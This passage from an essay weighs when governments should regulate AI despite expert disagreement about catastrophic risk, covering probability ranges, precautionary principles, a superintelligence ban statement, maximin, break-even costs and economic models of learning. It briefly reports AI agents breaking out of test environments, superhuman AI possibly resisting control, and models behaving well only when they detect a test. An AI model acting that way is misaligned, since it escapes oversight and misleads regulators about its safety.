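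It does, however, weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons. They remark that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, but astronomers are not divided about whether to expect one in the way that AI researchers are divided about AI.

### A range instead of one number

Thin evidence can't show that a probability of 4% is right and 5% is wrong. Many philosophers therefore represent a reasonable opinion with a set of probabilities, as Christensen explains in a note to his paper on disagreement. An official could say that the risk is between 0.1% and 20% without claiming that any figure in that range is the best estimate.

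A single probability can hide disagreement. A ticket in a fair lottery with ten tickets has a 10% chance of winning, and an even average of two camps that say 20% and 0.1% also comes to about 10%. Everybody can agree on the lottery figure, but neither camp believes the average. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, which argues that two identical estimates can call for different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely.

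Somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. Including every expert would not work, because answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey ran from 0% to 100%, and a range that wide rules nothing out. Evidence couldn't narrow it either, since doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero. The middle half of the December 2024 answers runs from 1% to 25%, but using it discards half the respondents only because their answers were unusual. It would be better to exclude experts based on their arguments or reliability, and to judge those the official would need Goldman's tests again.

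New evidence may not narrow the range, even if both camps accept it. If one camp put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%, a fact that doubled the odds would move them to 0.2% and 33%, widening the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 33.

Officials can settle some decisions with only a range of risk estimates. A rule worth adopting at any risk above 0.05% is justified throughout the range from 0.1% to 20%, and a rule worth adopting only above 30% is not justified anywhere in it. A rule worth adopting only above 5% is justified at the high end but not at the low end, and the range doesn't determine how officials should decide on it. They could judge it by the worst case, as maximin and some versions of the precautionary principle recommend, or they could give each end a weight, which turns the range back into a single number.

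## Does uncertainty about a catastrophe justify precaution?

Officials who have only a range of risk estimates will be undecided about some rules, so they need a principle for choosing. Environmental law offers the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty incompatible definitions of it.

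### Weak, strong and proportionate versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 1992. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas). This removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't oblige anyone to act. An AI company could accept the principle and still oppose every AI bill in Congress by arguing that none is cost-effective.

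The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They declared that the proponent of a potentially harmful activity "should bear the burden of proof". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that they also put more emphasis on taking measures than the Rio text, which only denies that uncertainty excuses inaction. The burden of proof decides the outcome when neither side can prove its case. On the same evidence, a company can go ahead with a frontier model if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but must stop if the company has to show that it is safe.

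The European Union's version lies between these two. Its treaties base environmental policy on the principle without defining it, and Carter and Peterson find this unhelpfully vague as a decision rule. In guidance from 2000, the European Commission added that precautionary measures should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones, and that officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Ekman explains in *Precautionary principle* that officials may also revise the measures as the science improves. This version comes closest to the argument for caution about AI, which is to start with tighter rules and loosen them later if the evidence allows.

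### A ban that lasts until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, applies the strong version to superhuman AI. It calls for prohibiting development until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, along with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement had 32,214 signatories when thezvi explained why he had signed it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

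Disagreement among experts usually makes a restriction harder to justify, but under this statement it keeps the restriction in force. Sceptics who publish reasons to doubt the danger can't get the restriction lifted until they persuade the worried researchers. Stuart Russell, another signatory, denies that the statement asks for a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right only if it is possible to meet the condition.

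The statement does not name anyone to certify a consensus. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, suggested an answer in a debate with Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript. Tegmark wants a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company would quantify its system's harms and benefits, and independent experts with no financial stake would decide whether to approve it. He thinks the law would not need to define superhuman AI, because it could list unacceptable harms and require the company to show that its system would not cause them.

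One of his examples is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He claims that it harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide, with very few in the United States, where the FDA had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. The true history supports him better than his own version, because it shows that requiring proof of safety can prevent harm.

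A panel of a dozen appointees could approve a system that half the field considers reckless, so its approval would not amount to scientific consensus. Tegmark's proposal is a licensing regime, which is easier to run than the prohibition his institute asked for but more prone to error.

Ball objects that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that a plane's parts and procedures meet known standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone can yet write such standards for a technology as general as AI. He also argues that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superhuman system to find out whether it is safe, so a ban on development would stop the research that could justify lifting it. Exempting an approved group of researchers would give that group a monopoly, which he considers dangerous in itself.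 According to thezvi, Ball said that the "until proven safe" part of the statement concerns him, and that he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superhuman AI permanently. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who supposed that the drafters had added that part to win over people like Ball.

thezvi concedes that nobody can prove a superhuman system safe and replies that people manage most dangerous things by reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That answers the point about negatives, but scientists would then have to agree on how safe is safe enough. Suppose a consensus meant that nine in ten AI researchers put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1% or less. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, only about a quarter did. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment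 of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. LeCun did not sign, and he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

A minority could also block a consensus indefinitely. If slightly more than one researcher in ten refused to accept any safety case, the ban would become permanent without any legislature having voted to make it so. Strong public support looks easier to achieve. In the institute's own survey, 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves up to 70% who might be persuaded.

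The declaration in *Say No To Reckless AI*, published by the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the condition but requires consensus that development "can be done" safely, rather than "will be done" as in the original. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists but doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. In that case, only the original wording would keep the ban in place.

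The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, possibly for decades, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

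The limit is far below superhuman AI. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, so nobody could legally train a similar model from scratch, though people could keep using existing models. Ball is therefore right to worry that this version of a ban would reach products people want. The team chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. A council that starts with the American and Chinese governments would run the agreement, so in practice those two governments, not the world's scientists, would probably decide when to relax it.

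A legislature that wants to use the statement's idea could name the panel that judges safety, state the level of risk it must find, and set a date for reviewing both. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to prohibit superhuman AI immediately instead of waiting for another warning shot. But even an immediate prohibition needs either a rule for ending it or an admission that it is permanent.

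### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends it for AI because it works without precise probabilities. If the worst result of regulating is a poorer world and the worst result of not regulating is extinction, a legislator following maximin would regulate.

If people always followed maximin, they would never cross a road. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have possible outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic.

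Maximin fits a decision better when estimates of the probabilities are less reliable. Superhuman AI clearly meets this condition, and the best argument that it does is Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates, though they would hardly welcome its use in support of maximin.

Extinction from AI also seems realistic enough. The philosopher Hopster writes that nobody should take precautions against every imaginable catastrophe, and that various authors have suggested requiring a minimum level of plausibility, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Many leading researchers take extinction from AI seriously, and AI agents have already broken out of their test environments, though the later steps towards extinction remain untested. Judging what is realistic takes a rough idea of probability, which the first condition assumes we lack, but an official can tell that a danger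 is not fanciful without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

It is much less clear whether people care little about the gains. Tegmark thinks they lose little by waiting, because controllable tools could still discover drugs and drive cars, and he would rather have superhuman AI safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three. Ball expects that by about 2030 a single system could have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and made a century of scientific progress in a decade, and he thinks a ban might well cover such a system. Someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about whether that progress happens. The condition holds for a duty to report accidents, since patients lose nothing by it, but probably fails for a long ban.

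Tokson does not discuss a further problem with maximin, which is that it compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. If mandatory audits reduced the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, extinction would still be possible with or without audits, so maximin would rank the two options equally. Strictly applied, maximin supports only a rule that removes the possibility of extinction, and even a global ban might not do that if somebody cheated. Tokson's claim that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is sensible, but it depends on probabilities, so maximin can't support it.

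A common repair is to calculate each option's average result using the least favourable probability in a reasonable range, and choose the option with the best average. Audits would then carry some weight. But Martin Peterson has argued on mathematical grounds against treating precaution as a precise decision rule, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends such results to deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on probabilities or on a model that would yield them. Much of the difficulty comes from giving safety absolute priority, because a person who always chose the option less likely to end in disaster would give up any benefit for the tiniest reduction in risk. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any one formula can capture precaution.

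Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight: ambiguity-aversion and risk-avoidance. An ambiguity-averse person cannot assign precise probabilities and so decides as if they were unfavourable. A risk-avoiding person gives bad outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak considers risk-avoidance the better foundation for precaution. Expert disagreement is essential only to the argument from ambiguity-aversion. If every AI researcher agreed on a 2% chance of catastrophe, an ambiguity-averse legislator would lose her reason for extra caution, but a risk-avoiding one would not.

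### The break-even probability

A legislator can also justify caution by ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, without giving the worst case any special status. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a rule, r the share of that chance which the rule removes, L the loss if catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C.

The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than the break-even probability, C / (r × L).

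Suppose a catastrophe would cost 20 years of world output and a rule removes 10% of the risk. If the rule costs 0.02 years of output, or a little over $2 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.02 / (0.1 × 20), which is 1%. For a lighter rule that costs 0.001 years, or a little over $100 billion, the break-even probability is 0.05%. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how much the break-even probability depends on r.

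| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability if the rule costs 0.02 years of output | Break-even probability if it costs 0.001 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% |

Expert disagreement matters to a decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both groups should support the lighter rule if it removes 10% of the risk. They should disagree about the more expensive rule, because only the AI experts' estimate is above its break-even probability of 1%. Pooling the estimates would therefore help only with the decision about the more expensive rule.

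Lost output is a crude measure of the harm if everyone died. It leaves out what people would pay to stay alive and everyone who would have been born later, and counting either could make L many times larger. If L were 200 years of output instead of 20, every break-even probability in the table would fall to a tenth of its value.

By the same arithmetic, judging by the worst case could justify very expensive rules. With L at 20 years and r at 10%, an official who always assumed a 20% risk would accept a rule costing up to 0.4 years of output, or more than $40 trillion. The limit would be 0.002 years, or a little over $200 billion, for an official who always assumed a 0.1% risk. Few people would be comfortable defending a $40 trillion rule if the sceptics turned out to be right.

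Ball's reasoning is much like the formula, although he opposes a ban. In 2024, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill about AI disasters that cause more than $500 million in damage, because he did not see how the models of the time would soon become that dangerous. He said a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind, and OpenAI released one, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill. Ball concluded that the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic was still low but had risen by a large fraction. A year later, with p higher, he supported SB 53, a narrower law with a lower C.

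Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01% when asked in the debate, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he does not consider the concept serious. Even a 0.01% chance would justify spending up to about $20 billion on a rule that removes a tenth of the risk.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) tries to make the case for caution with as few assumptions as possible. He thinks superhuman AI is only a matter of time and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so he argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He also thinks nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, and concludes that the danger calls for urgent research and precautionary measures.

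The 1% in this argument is the chance that superhuman AI arrives, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If it had a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe once it did, the combined risk would be 0.1%. That is above the 0.05% needed to justify the lighter rule in the example but below the 1% needed for the more expensive one. Chappell doesn't specify which precautions to take and argues only against people who dismiss the subject. A sceptic can still reply that superhuman AI is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade and that today's methods lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning efficiently. But to reject Chappell's conclusion, the sceptic has to be more than 99% sure that it won't arrive in that time, even though several companies are trying to build it and many experts think they might succeed.

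### Catastrophic tails

The economist Martin Weitzman offered a different argument for caution in his 2009 work on climate change. It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which covers extreme and unlikely outcomes. The argument depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing one year of world output, a 1% chance of losing ten years and a 0.1% chance of losing a hundred. Each of these adds 0.1 years to the expected loss. If the pattern continued forever, the total would grow without limit, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the danger. But if each tenfold increase in the loss were a hundred times less likely, the amounts added would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 0.11 years. Economists call a tail fat if the probabilities fall as slowly as in either of these examples,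 and thin if they fall much faster, as in a bell curve. Only a fat tail can make the total grow without limit, but some fat tails, like the one in the second example, do not.

Weitzman argued that scarce data gives a probability distribution fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes should be considered more likely. A town with ten years of flood records can't estimate well how much floods vary, so it should assign a higher probability to a huge flood than a town with the same average and a thousand years of records. There are no records for superhuman AI, so by this reasoning our ignorance is itself a cause for concern.

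William Nordhaus, another climate economist, pointed out that the result depends on strong assumptions. Weitzman's model gave unlimited weight to losses that bring people close to having nothing. If no loss can exceed a hundred years of output, the sum above stops at 0.3 years, an ordinary loss to weigh against others. Extinction would be an immense loss but probably not an infinite one, at least as governments usually count losses, so the argument for AI again depends on p × r × L.

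An unlimited expected loss would be useless as a guide anyway, because a government couldn't spend everything it has on AI and also on engineered pandemics. Weitzman's point about data still holds despite these objections. Officials who know little about a danger should be slow to treat its worst outcomes as negligible.

### Does precaution forbid regulation too?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" because it does not specify how much precaution is enough. According to Ethics Unwrapped, he also calls it "incoherent" because it demands proof that a technology is harmless but does not demand the same proof for regulation. Holding back AI could cost lives by slowing vaccine development, to use one of the programme's examples. Anyone who had to rule out serious harm before acting could therefore neither build AI nor regulate it. *Implementing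 the Precautionary Principle* (2023) similarly says that the principle, taken to its logical conclusion, could block action even against a serious and imminent threat.

This is a good objection to the strong version. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures, or the European one, which has officials also examine the costs of acting. *Implementing the Precautionary Principle* recommends estimating the risks and benefits of each course of action even if the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three or so. Estimates of existential risk are much rougher than that, but many of the costs of regulation are easier to estimate, and they provide part of what is needed to calculate the break-even probability.

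Sunstein also suspects that the principle appeals to people because they dislike losses more than they enjoy gains and trust whatever seems natural. Ethics Unwrapped replies that opponents of regulation have their own bias, because profits from selling AI today are easier to picture than a disaster that may never come. Neither bias shows who is right about AI. Ethics Unwrapped also doubts that the principle helps much with AI until more of the facts are certain. But the principle is meant to guide decisions under uncertainty, so it would be pointless if officials could use it only once the uncertainty was gone.

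### Very small probabilities

If the potential loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe could seem to justify any precaution, however burdensome. One reply is to ignore risks below some threshold, which Carter and Peterson call a de minimis requirement, after the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles. The threshold has to apply to an activity's total risk. Otherwise a company could train ten models, each just below the limit, and impose nearly ten times the permitted risk.

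Keeping L finite also helps. With the figures used above, a one-in-a-million risk would justify spending only about $200 million to remove a tenth of it. More importantly, most informed estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny by the standards governments already use. Tegmark says a nuclear company must show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. A reactor that only just met this standard would have about a 0.1% chance of a meltdown per decade, and a meltdown would kill far fewer people than an existential catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, because nuclear engineers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody can do that for superhuman AI. But it does show that governments regulate one-in-a-thousand risks.

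### What if nobody knows whether the rule works?

The hardest worry to answer is about r, the effect of a rule. Because the formula multiplies p by r, a tenfold error in r matters as much as a tenfold error in p, the danger. Supporters of early rules have put far more effort into estimating p.

For a halt, r depends heavily on design. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without global enforcement, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Whether either pause would reduce the risk much depends on what researchers could learn about safety in that time.

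The formula uses only the average value of r, so uncertainty about r need not prevent a decision. If a rule has an even chance of removing 20% of the risk or doing nothing, r is 10%. But a rule can also increase the risk, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. If it had a 50% chance of removing 20% of the risk, a 25% chance of doing nothing and a 25% chance of adding 20%, the average would fall to 5% and the break-even probability would double. If the average were negative, the rule would not be worth having at any value of p, and evidence that AI was more dangerous would count against it.

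Averaging p and r separately can also mislead. Rules may work worst where the danger is greatest, perhaps because regulators can't keep up with AI that improves itself quickly. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the risk is 20% and a rule removes 2% of it. In the other, the risk is 0.1% and the rule removes 18% of it. Multiplying the average risk (about 10%) by the average effect (10%) gives a reduction of about one percentage point. The actual average reduction is about 0.2 points, because the rule does little when the risk is high.

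In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, an interview recorded in September 2025, Ball concludes from his uncertainty about which rules will help that governments should prefer "robust" measures they are unlikely to regret. Many of these would also make ordinary AI products more reliable. Legislators can run trials to learn about r, which they cannot do for p. A regulator could plant known faults in a test model, send in several teams of auditors and count how many faults each team finds. The result would not show how a superhuman system would behave, but auditors who missed most of the faults in today's models would be unlikely to do better with more capable ones.

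## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

Legislators who do not know how great a danger is or how well a rule would work can wait to act until they know more. Waiting is sensible if the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm and governments will then act on it. Many opponents of early regulation also think a bad rule is worse than none.

### What can go wrong with early rules

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, has argued for more than a decade for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try out a new technology without asking anyone, and the government steps in only when somebody shows that it does serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, the reverse of the Wingspread declaration. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that extreme talk about AI pushes politicians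 towards strict rules that could discourage or stop useful innovation. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to the language of extinction, which they think distracts from other risks. They quote many examples of it, including Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The quotations show that some of the rhetoric is extreme, but the claims may still be true.

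Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, gives a more specific reason to wait in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute. She argues that legislators know only the dangers of the past. When cars appeared, the law required a man with a flag to walk in front of them, because runaway horses and carriages had hurt people. But a driver could control an engine better than a horse, so the rule addressed a danger that cars had reduced. It also taught pedestrians to watch for the man, which left them unprepared for fast cars once he was gone. Britain had introduced the rule in 1865 for steam engines on roads, and it required an escort on foot for light vehicles until 1896.

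Howell contrasts AI with medicines. The people a new drug might harm are those who take it, and testers have some idea which doses are unsafe. An AI developer often doesn't know who will build on its model or what they will do with it, so a rule copied from drug testing may check for the wrong things. This is also a problem for her case for waiting, because if nobody knows which harms to look for, a government that waits may not recognise the first signs of trouble.

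Bad rules can outlast the reasons for them. Officials build careers on enforcing a law, and companies that have paid to comply may defend it because it keeps out smaller competitors. A weak law can also reduce public trust. Howell thinks that politicians who face an unfamiliar danger feel pressure to do something, whether or not it helps, and that people then feel safer than they are. If an accident followed, voters would have less reason to trust the next law, and most Americans already doubt that their government can regulate AI.

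In the meantime, Howell would rely on existing law, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, and on developers' own interest in not releasing harmful products. She cites a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI that year. The count is reassuring about everyday use but is weak evidence about rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A lawsuit also could not compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe.

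### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma regulators face with any new technology. At first they can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

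Nuclear power shows how a technology becomes hard to change. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, cites research on how military needs, more than safety or efficiency, determined early choices about reactors, which then constrained later ones. He sees a similar risk in AI, because companies and scientists compete on the same benchmarks and concentrate on a few kinds of system. If those turn out to be harmful, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace them. He therefore wants public money for the kinds of AI that companies neglect, which a government could provide before knowing which kind is dangerous.

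Howell stresses the first half of the dilemma, while supporters of early rules stress the second. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and favoring decisions that people can easily correct. By that standard, an AI law should include a review date, and a hospital should not come to depend on an AI system it could never remove.

Governments have often managed to control ordinary technologies late, though the delay did harm. They took lead out of petrol decades after doctors first warned about it. With superhuman AI, late control might be impossible, because the system could resist it. There is also less time. According to *Radical Optionality*, earlier technologies took decades to get from a breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI's capabilities advance within months. The paper concludes that governments should build up their capacity to regulate now, whether they are optimistic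 or pessimistic about AI.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists can put a value on delaying an irreversible decision. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied development that can't be undone, such as flooding a valley for a dam. Suppose the dam is worth 10, and the valley has an even chance of turning out to be worth 16 or nothing. Building now yields 10, compared with an average of 8 for keeping the valley. But a government that waits until it knows the valley's value can keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam if it isn't, for an average of 13. Waiting is worth 3 more than building now, minus any loss from the delay.

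This gain is the option value of waiting, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. According to the OECD, which uses the older term "quasi-option value", it exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more.

Building a superhuman system and regulating AI may both be hard to reverse. Creating such a system may be impossible to undo, so restraint keeps open the choice of building one later. But nobody can recover the money already spent on complying with regulation, and legislators may never repeal the law. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models environmental policies for which permanent damage is a reason to adopt them sooner and permanent costs are a reason to wait.

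Sims reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the second effect is often larger in environmental policy. That supports the case for waiting, but it may not carry over to AI. A power company cannot recover the money it spent on the wrong filter, whereas an AI company that files an unnecessary accident report loses only a few days' work. The harm from a long ban would be harder to reverse, because research teams would break up and some patients would die before anyone found a cure.

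Legislators can write a law so that it is easier to undo. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators of new technologies, by default, keep updating their rules as they learn. Congress could, for example, make an AI law expire after three years unless members vote to renew it. A mistake would then do less harm, but companies would get a regular chance to lobby against the law.

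### A worked example

Whether to wait depends heavily on how likely evidence is to arrive in time. Suppose a fully effective rule costs 1, a catastrophe costs 100, and the chance of catastrophe without a rule is 3%. A government can adopt the rule now or wait. If it waits and clear evidence of danger arrives in time, it can still adopt the rule at the same cost. If the danger is real but no clear evidence arrives in time, the catastrophe happens.

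Acting now costs 1 for certain. Let q be the chance that evidence arrives in time if the danger is real. The average cost of waiting is then

0.03 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 100] = 3 − 2.97q.

This is less than 1 only if q is more than 2/2.97, or about 67%, so a government that expects a two-in-three chance of a clear warning should be roughly indifferent between acting and waiting.

Whether it is better to wait also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance is no higher than the rule's break-even probability, here 1%, waiting is better however small q is. If the chance is 10%, waiting is better only if q is above 91%.

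The arguments for and against early rules correspond to changes in the example's assumptions:

| Change, with the chance of catastrophe still at 3% | Waiting wins only if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The early rule costs 2, because nobody can repeal it | 34% |
| Repeal recovers half the early rule's cost if AI proves harmless | 84% |
| Acting later costs 10, because the economy depends on AI | 74% |
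| The early rule removes only half the danger | 17% |
| The same, but for another 1 legislators can remove the rest once evidence arrives | 33% |

Howell's point about the man with the flag makes the biggest difference to whether waiting is better. If early rules miss half of the danger and nobody can amend them, a one-in-five chance of a timely warning is enough to justify waiting. If the rules can be amended, the chance has to be one in three.

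A government may be able to raise q, which the example has so far treated as fixed, by adopting rules that produce evidence. If q is 50%, waiting costs about 1.5 on average. If a reporting requirement costs 0.1 and raises q to 80%, the average cost falls to about 0.7, including the cost of the requirement. That is less than the cost of the full rule and less than half the cost of waiting without the reports.

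### What models of learning find

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

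In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

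In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the potential damage grows along with the capabilities, and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The final version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), specifies that this holds when the damage is large. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly in the model, because they bear only part of the harm.

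The numbers are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling an estimate of existential risk from an AI Impacts survey, to allow for lesser harms, and they say the right values are hugely uncertain. More importantly, they assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, and would learn just as much if nobody used AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this assumption "independent learning", and Arrow and Fisher also made it about their valley. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might help people learn or might increase the risk.

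Gans assumes the opposite, that regulators discover a harm only if people use AI, and are more likely to discover it when use is wider. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full use reveals whether it is harmful. People stop using it if it is, and otherwise gain another 1 in the second period. That gain has a 70% chance and is discounted by a tenth, so it is worth 0.63 today, and adopting AI gains 0.43 on average overall.

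With these numbers, adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 39%. If people could learn nothing from adopting it, the limit would be 25%. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error that would raise the 39% limit to 61%.) His results also depend on whether people can stop using AI once they have adopted it, and on whether the regulator starts out as an optimist, who expects AI to do more good than harm, or a pessimist, who expects the reverse.

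| How regulators learn | If people can stop using AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists should adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No effect on early adoption | Optimists should adopt more slowly, no effect for pessimists |

Gans's argument for adopting AI quickly is about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophe with a different kind of AI from today's. The argument does not extend to existential catastrophe, because real use would reveal that danger only when the catastrophe happened. Even in his model, the best level of early adoption is zero if people cannot stop using AI and the possible damage is large enough compared with the benefit.

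Each assumption fits some of AI's dangers. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without using AI in the real world. But before release, developers can measure an AI agent's ability to break into computers, provided their tests are properly isolated. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that some of AI's consequences will be hard to reverse. Instead of a pause, he wants more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. This approach would suit a school trying out AI tutors, but it helps less with frontier development, where a company's own test can be dangerous.

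Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study the regulation of development itself. In their model, the regulator doesn't know what developers will learn about a technology's harms and benefits, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. That policy resembles a sandbox, in which developers can experiment under supervision. They pay no extra tax on research until they reach a fixed limit, and then they must stop. Leaving research untaxed up to the limit keeps developers as responsive as possible to what they discover. For frontier AI, the limit might be an amount of computing power, but someone would still have to decide how much is safe.

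### How much proof should governments demand?

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they risk needless or ineffective rules, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Better testing doesn't fully solve this, because the report also finds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would seem safer to regulators than it is.

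Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much proof repeats the delays over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print both statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, the California bill that Ball also opposed, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are strikingly similar, but that doesn't settle much, because people have also asked for more evidence, in much the same words, about dangers that turned out to be imaginary.

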